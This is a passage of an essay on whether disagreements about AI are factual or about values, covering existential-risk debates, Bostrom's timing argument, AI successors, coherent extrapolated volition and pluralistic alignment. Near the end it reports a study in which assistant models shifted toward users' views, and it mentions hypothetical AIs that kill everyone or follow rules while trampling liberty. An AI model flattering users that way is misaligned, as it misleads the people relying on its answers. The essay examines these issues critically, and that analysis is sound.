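For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of good AIs could recover from a disaster, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology is relevant to a failure that allows no second attempt. Four further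 disagreements follow from the one about gradual improvement.

The models found 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk. The table gives average shares across nearly all of these pairs. The definitional row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows from the total.

| Type of premise | What it states | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
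| Forecast | What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Causal | What leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Definitional | What a term covers | about 5% | about 4% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The last two columns show that guests did not disagree about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it. They stated many facts but seldom disagreed about them, while they disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as their use of forecasts would suggest. Only about a ninth of the root divergences were evaluative. The debate about jobs was even more lopsided, with forecasts making up 47.8 per cent of the root divergences and evaluations 6.7 per cent.

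Values seem to matter more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued on the podcast that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't contest her measurements, but he thinks real human contact is preferable anyway, and another study of loneliness wouldn't change his view. Evaluative disagreements made up 33.4 per cent of the divergences in this debate, although only 25.6 per cent of the premises were evaluative. The excess wasn't statistically significant, as there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare. Causal disagreements were still the most common kind.

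Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of the public, or even of AI experts, and the study covers only the reasons they gave in conversation. People are also most likely to leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises from the rest of the argument. The models may have inferred conventional values, which would make the speakers look more alike than they are. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This supports the extraction but doesn't test how well the models sorted the disagreements.

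Koçak and colleagues answer that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion, even though it lasted months, during which unstated values could have emerged. This supports their view less than they suggest, because the participants spent those months on probabilities.

Values can matter even when they make up a small share of a disagreement, because a single value judgment can decide what someone recommends. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about two causal questions, whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will adjust without government help. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action on behalf of the people it harms. Economists could settle both causal questions without resolving this disagreement about values.

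Experts may also disagree because some of them know less about AI safety than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, and a correlation can't show whether learning about these ideas makes people worry or the reverse. The adversarial collaboration suggests that knowledge alone wouldn't end the disagreement, because the sceptics there understood the arguments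 and still didn't believe them.

This complicates the foreign-aid example. Alexander's readers had objected that some factual beliefs barely respond to evidence, but they were mostly thinking of religion and conspiracy theories. In this case, the people who failed to agree included some of the best forecasters, and they had agreed to look for whatever would change their minds. So failure to agree after a long debate is poor evidence that the two sides want different things. Koçak and colleagues hope that research will narrow disagreements about causes and that forecasts will shift as events unfold. They may be right, but people have to decide what to do about AI before those events happen.

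### The same risk and opposite verdicts

Once people have estimated a risk, their values can matter a great deal in deciding whether to take it. Suppose that building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Extinction would shorten the lives of the 8 billion people now alive by 40 years each, while success would lengthen them by 40 years each. The expected gain per person is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 40 = 32 years, or 256 billion years in all. Someone who cares only about how long these people live should go ahead.

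Now suppose that extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives of 80 years each. That is 8 trillion years of life, so a 10 per cent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 800 billion years. The total is now 544 billion years below zero, which reverses the verdict. The two people can agree on every fact, including that the 100 billion lives are at stake, and still disagree about whether it is a loss if someone never comes to exist.

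This is close to the disagreement Alexander described on Slate Star Codex between him and his former girlfriend about creating extra happy people. His view doesn't commit him to building superintelligence, since he could oppose extinction for plenty of other reasons, but only she could use this particular argument against it.

The figures below come from the same calculation, using the final forecasts from the adversarial collaboration and treating every existential catastrophe as extinction. They are expected years of life gained or lost, in billions.

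| Chance of extinction | Counting only people alive now | Counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (median sceptic) | +319 | +310 |
| 10% | +256 | −544 |
| 20% (median concerned) | +192 | −1,408 |

Whether future people count determines the decision under the concerned group's forecast but makes no difference under the sceptics'. Whether a factual disagreement matters can also depend on one's values. Someone who counts only the living would go ahead under either forecast, and so would have little reason to care which group was right.

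The sum assumes that humanity faces no other threat and that the only choices are to build superintelligence now or never. It also leaves out that a successful superintelligence might protect future generations or give them better lives, which would give someone who counts those generations a reason to build it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a real argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, assuming that it keeps people as healthy as 20-year-olds. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than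 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, and life was no better than before, the limit under his formula would be about 33 per cent.

Bostrom adopts a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for later the "impersonal" perspective, which also counts people who might come to exist. In 2003 he argued from the impersonal perspective that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper omits other important factors and doesn't settle which timeline would be best all things considered.

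Most of the paper is about when to launch, not whether to. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In many of Bostrom's models the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. The best timing depends partly on facts, such as how fast safety research progresses, and partly on how much people care about the distant future and how willing they are to gamble with the years they already have. Old and sick people also have less time to wait, so other things being equal they should want an earlier launch than young and healthy people. The two groups could agree about the facts and want the same thing, a long life, and still disagree about when to launch. This is a conflict of interests, as in most of Alexander's original account of conflict theory.

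The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he observes that Bostrom still believes superintelligence could cause extinction, but objects that Bostrom's models leave out future generations, whom Häggström cares about. He also suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was mad. He has no survey to support this guess about other people's values. Whether or not the guess is right, he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still believe that this consent is required.

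### Whether AI successors would be acceptable

These calculations treat human extinction as a loss, at least for the people who die. Some people in technology are less sure that AI replacing humanity would be bad. The adversarial collaboration touched on this when it asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The researchers noted that not all participants would regard this as bad, and a reader of their summary asked whether this would include people carefully choosing AIs as their successors.

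In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses a well-known quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page reportedly called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Alexander had thought that an unbridgeable difference of values separated the two men, but then realised that he could imagine some futures in which he would side with Musk and others in which he would side with Page.

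In one of these futures, AIs resemble clever people. They live peacefully alongside humans, and some merge with them. Eventually they settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about philosophy and remember their ancestors fondly. In the other, an AI that isn't conscious kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could accept something like the first and would consider the second a catastrophe. If Page expects the first and Musk the second, they may be disagreeing mostly about what AIs will be like.

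As with the hijackers, this shows that different expectations could explain the disagreement, but not that they do. Some of these expectations are also hard to check. Alexander puts a lot of weight on whether the AIs would be conscious, and nobody knows how to establish that. He thinks the hopeful prediction that humans will merge with AI is probably wrong. People have never merged with their tools, and in chess, teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for only about ten years before the human stopped adding anything.

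Alexander would still object even if all the facts turned out well. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and have hopes and dreams of their own. He would still want humans to defeat them, and bets that Page would too. He doesn't think this is prejudice in favour of his own species, just as it wouldn't have been racist for Native Americans to want English colonists not to wipe them out. He thinks people have rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't take over by force.

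Some people may not share this objection. An essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025) attributes to some technologists the view that digital consciousness is worth as much as biological consciousness, and a version of "might makes right". The latter is a critic's description, and they might reject it. But someone who did hold that view would have a fundamental value difference with Alexander, because he has already granted every fact about how wonderful the successors would be.

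The difference wouldn't neatly separate people who worry about AI from people who don't. Field asked experts whether some AIs, now or in the future, might have welfare that people should care about. The safety researchers, who were the group most worried about what AI might do to humans, were also the most inclined to agree. They averaged 4.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship.

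## What the argument implies for aligning AI with people who disagree

Alexander's essay mentions AI only to contrast people with an agent that has one fixed goal. It does not discuss AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values, so its lessons for alignment are inferences. However, a group of researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, has used his earlier post on conflict and mistake theory in an argument about alignment.

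Alignment researchers need some idea of what values are and whose values they mean, but they often state neither. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. In 82 per cent, preferences stood in for values, typically as a choice between two answers from a model. The reviewers found the papers by following citations from four influential papers on training models on human judgments, so the sample was bound to favour preferences. This doesn't explain as readily why 91 per cent didn't refer to any specific group of people whose values the AI should follow.

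Three questions about values are easy to confuse: how much people differ now, whether they would still differ after learning the facts and thinking carefully, and whether some values conflict with no common measure for ranking them. Two people who disagree today might agree after a year of reflection, and one person can be torn between two values without disagreeing with anybody. Alexander's examples of the bell curve and the two husbands are about how people differ now. He says much less about whether they would still differ after reflection, although readers often take his hope for mutual understanding as a prediction that everyone would eventually agree.

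### Acting on what people would want

The best-known alignment proposal based on reflection is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is there. Giving him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was in it. Yudkowsky wants a powerful AI to work out, in the same way, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together", and to act where those wishes agree.

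Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a mild and confused wish of 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone towards one particular future, and where people's wishes diverged it would leave their options open. If it couldn't predict their wishes at all, it should shut down safely. Yudkowsky revised some of this almost immediately, and came to think that the rules about agreement might not belong in the starting process, whose main purpose is to find out what system people would want to replace it with.

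Yudkowsky also has a version of Alexander's hijackers. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who keep all their usual morals but fear making a mistake that ruins the future of Islam. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, but they might tell him not to trust his present self and to include all of humanity in the extrapolation. They would expect this to lead everyone to Islam, and he would expect something else, but both could accept the same procedure.

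This is an attractive way to avoid a fight, but it works only for people who think they might be wrong. It also lets them agree because each side expects a different result, and at least one side will be disappointed. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He considers a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off, but he thinks programmers who adjusted the process until they liked the result would be taking over the world.

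Some people expect reflection to remove a lot of disagreement. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that a Catholic and a utilitarian who wants to maximise pleasure would end up with compatible extrapolated wishes, because Catholicism is false and wouldn't survive careful thought. The piece treats religious doctrine as a factual belief, as Alexander does when he discusses the hijackers. But a former Catholic might still think euthanasia is wrong, as many people who were never Catholic do. The piece calls Catholicism a relatively easy case and says people will probably disagree about how many moral disputes resemble it.

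### Living with disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) object to what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Similarly, they think one can drop convergence and still have a theory of AI safety.

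They classify coherent extrapolated volition as a form of mistake theory, because it treats people's present disagreements as noise to filter out. Their approach is closer to conflict theory, though without Alexander's emphasis on one group dominating another. In their view, courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise hold societies together, and people can follow the rules of a parliament without sharing each other's aims. They would give AI systems more information about the setting they operate in, let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, and keep updating those norms through feedback. They would also divide authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

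The charge against Yudkowsky is only partly fair. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand unifying moral theory, and he designed the AI to act only where people's wishes cohered, so he doesn't need everyone to converge on everything. But he gives people's idealised wishes precedence over their actual ones, and he needs enough convergence for the AI to do something useful. Leibo and colleagues are right that this is a substantial assumption.

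Their evidence against it is weaker than they suggest. They say that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think, and the studies they cite include the paper on liberals' and conservatives' moral foundations that Ozy had used. That paper compares the views people hold now, so it can't show what they would think under ideal conditions, which nobody has ever been in. The eight-week collaboration on AI risk is more relevant, since able people argued in good faith and hardly changed their minds, but it also fell far short of ideal conditions.

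Another problem is that Leibo and colleagues largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, because communities differ over what counts as good evidence, but later distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. They need something like this second distinction, because people who disagree about whether a vaccine works should run a trial before they seek a compromise.

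Ozy's later essay on Thing of Things shows how hard it is to predict the result of reflection, even for people who think about ethics a lot. Ozy is not a moral realist, but points out that if 9,999 people in 10,000 agreed at reflective equilibrium, that would be close enough to moral realism for practical purposes. Whether people would converge also affects what one should do now. Ozy wants to educate people and help them reason if they would converge, but otherwise it makes more sense to have children, teach them one's own values, and create media whose heroes share those values.

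Ozy's test case is Richard Hanania, a political writer who said he cared more about pronouns than about genocide. Ozy first thinks Hanania can't have read enough about atrocities. Ozy then imagines aliens kidnapping them both and giving them all the time and knowledge they need. Ozy can't believe that this would produce moral outrage at blue hair, but finds it presumptuous to insist that Hanania would be the one to change. Perhaps Ozy is the unusual one, or perhaps people would settle on thousands of different moralities.

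Ozy also admits being tempted to put psilocybin in the water supply, because it makes people more open to new experiences and Ozy doesn't much like people who aren't. That dislike is no more principled than disliking blue hair. Ozy therefore proposes a truce in which nobody loses a job over their hair and nobody drugs anyone else. Most people should prefer this to an all-out war over values, because they care more about controlling their own lives than other people's. But Ozy concedes that someone who expected to win might prefer to fight, and reaches no firm conclusion about convergence.

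Hanania replied below the essay that he also finds reflective equilibrium a useful idea. He thinks few people who reached it would want blue hair or androgyny, because evolution has given people a desire to attract mates. So he expects others to converge on something like his own tastes, much as Ozy had been inclined to expect them to converge on compassion. He said he would find polyamory somewhat disgusting whatever happened. But he also said that Ozy had underestimated how libertarian he was and that he was mostly happy to live and let live, so the two of them can accept much the same truce even if they disagree about where reflection leads.

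This is close to Alexander's conclusion on Slate Star Codex that people with endless small differences and a few deep ones have to coexist. He is optimistic that people can understand each other without agreeing, as he and his former girlfriend did. Leibo and colleagues use his term "mistake theory" for the view they oppose, but they could accept nearly all of his practical advice.

Alexander would disagree more with Leibo and colleagues about debate. He recommends reasoned debate because he thinks it favours whoever is right. If each community has its own standards of evidence, as Leibo and colleagues believe, debate may instead favour the side whose standards are being used. Alexander's essay also suggests a problem with their plan to let communities customise AI. He thinks members of every group differ in their values, so an AI adapted to a church or a trade union might follow the leaders'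 stated principles but suit many members badly.

### Values with no common measure

Even complete agreement might not settle what an AI should do. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whose value pluralism one of Alexander's readers had applied to Iran, thought that real values such as liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, can conflict without anyone having misunderstood them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have meant that there is no "common currency" for comparing them in the abstract, and no general rule for deciding which should take priority. Everyone could reach the same reflective equilibrium, and it could still contain an unresolved conflict between justice and mercy.

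Each of Alexander's two husbands gets his principle by dismissing half of his own conduct as noise. Berlin would say that both halves reflect real commitments, and that whichever principle a husband chooses leaves out one of those commitments.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies Berlin's value pluralism to alignment. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. If some values have no common measure, there is no correct way to weight them, and more data about people's choices won't reveal one. An engineer can keep several goals separate and discard only the options that are worse on some goal and better on none, but the AI still has to pick one of the remaining options. For example, a system that moderates online posts must either remove a post or leave it up, however it represents free expression and safety.

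Spizzirri concludes that fixing an AI's values permanently is a mistake, and wants them to remain open to revision. That seems sensible, but revision doesn't supply the missing weights. Berlin is also less clearly right than Spizzirri suggests, since philosophers still dispute what Berlin meant by incommensurability and whether the idea is coherent. And Berlin thought that people without a formula should first avoid extremes of suffering and then look for compromises that suit the particular situation, so their choices need not be arbitrary.

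### One question about foreign aid

People already ask AI systems about contested subjects, before anyone has settled what those people would think on reflection. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable one answers faithfully from a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic one gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

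Suppose someone asks 100 people whether the government should spend more on foreign aid. Thirty want to cut it, 50 want to keep it as it is, 19 want to raise it, and one wants to move the Medicaid budget to clinics in Africa.

An Overton pluralistic model would explain the cases for cutting, keeping and raising aid. It isn't clear whether the model should also include the Medicaid plan. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population would agree with it or if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it. One person in 100 isn't a significant part, but the argument that a dollar buys more health in Africa might count as evidence. Somebody has to decide what to include, and a model that includes too much can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one.

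A steerable model would answer as a nativist or a cosmopolitan on request. If it reasons from the nativist's stated principle, it may oppose sending help after a tsunami, even though many nativists support sending it. Alexander's two husbands would choose opposite settings and get opposite advice, although they behave identically. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes, and relying on stated principles makes this more likely.

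A distributionally pluralistic model would recommend cutting aid in about 30 conversations out of 100 and keeping it in 50. This would help predict a survey, but it would be odd as advice because the answer would depend on chance. If a party turned against aid and 15 of its supporters moved from keeping it to cutting it, the model would have to recommend cutting aid 45 times and keeping it 35 times to remain accurate. If Alexander is right about party politics, the supporters' instincts wouldn't have changed, so the model would reflect what people say and may be no closer to what they value. Sorensen and colleagues also report early evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching a population's range of answers.

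### Finding agreement and keeping disagreement visible

AI might also help people with different values find common ground. *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Joe Edelman, covers how much bitter political enemies value the same things and whether AI could mediate neutrally between them. A mediator might draft a statement that both sides could sign. But people can sign the same statement and mean different things by it, which is the reverse of what happens to Alexander's husbands.

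*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that AI systems already agree with their users too much. Developers train assistants on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A nativist who asks about foreign aid may therefore hear that charity begins at home, while a cosmopolitan may hear that borders are morally arbitrary. Together, these answers could perfectly match the distribution of views in the population, yet neither user would encounter a view they didn't already hold.

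Vishwarupe and colleagues want assistants to admit the limits of any view they express, to point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and to change position only for a principled reason. They call the last "repair", and distinguish it from giving in because the user is annoyed. In a small test on contested questions, with 198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o, both models shifted towards the user's view and scored poorly on repair. Newer models have replaced both, so the test is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how common it is now. The researchers acknowledge that somebody has to decide which reasons count as principled, and that people with different values may disagree about this too.

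Alexander's essay gives their proposal qualified support. An assistant that answered the nativist with "conservatives believe this and liberals believe that" would show that people disagree, but it would also reinforce a picture of two camps that Alexander thinks is false. It might do better to ask the nativist why he gave money after the tsunami. That would show him a conflict within his own values and perhaps make the cosmopolitan easier to understand.

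This approach relies on the nativist already having some sympathy for foreigners. Alexander assumes that even the hijacker has some sympathy for the child under the falling anvil. Gushee's *A First Encounter with Isaiah Berlin* quotes Berlin's similar view that human ends are many, but "not infinitely many: they must be within the human horizon".

An artificial agent need not have any of these instincts. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that people overlook their shared emotional psychology because they can take it for granted with one another. If programmers gave an AI ten moral rules, a human reader would interpret them using hundreds of other drives that the rules don't mention. The AI might follow the rules and disregard everything else, for example by protecting people from harm at the cost of their liberty. A model trained on human writing can describe the impulse to save the child, but that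 doesn't show that it has the impulse. Alexander's reasons for expecting common ground with a political opponent, or even a terrorist, therefore don't justify expecting it with an AI.
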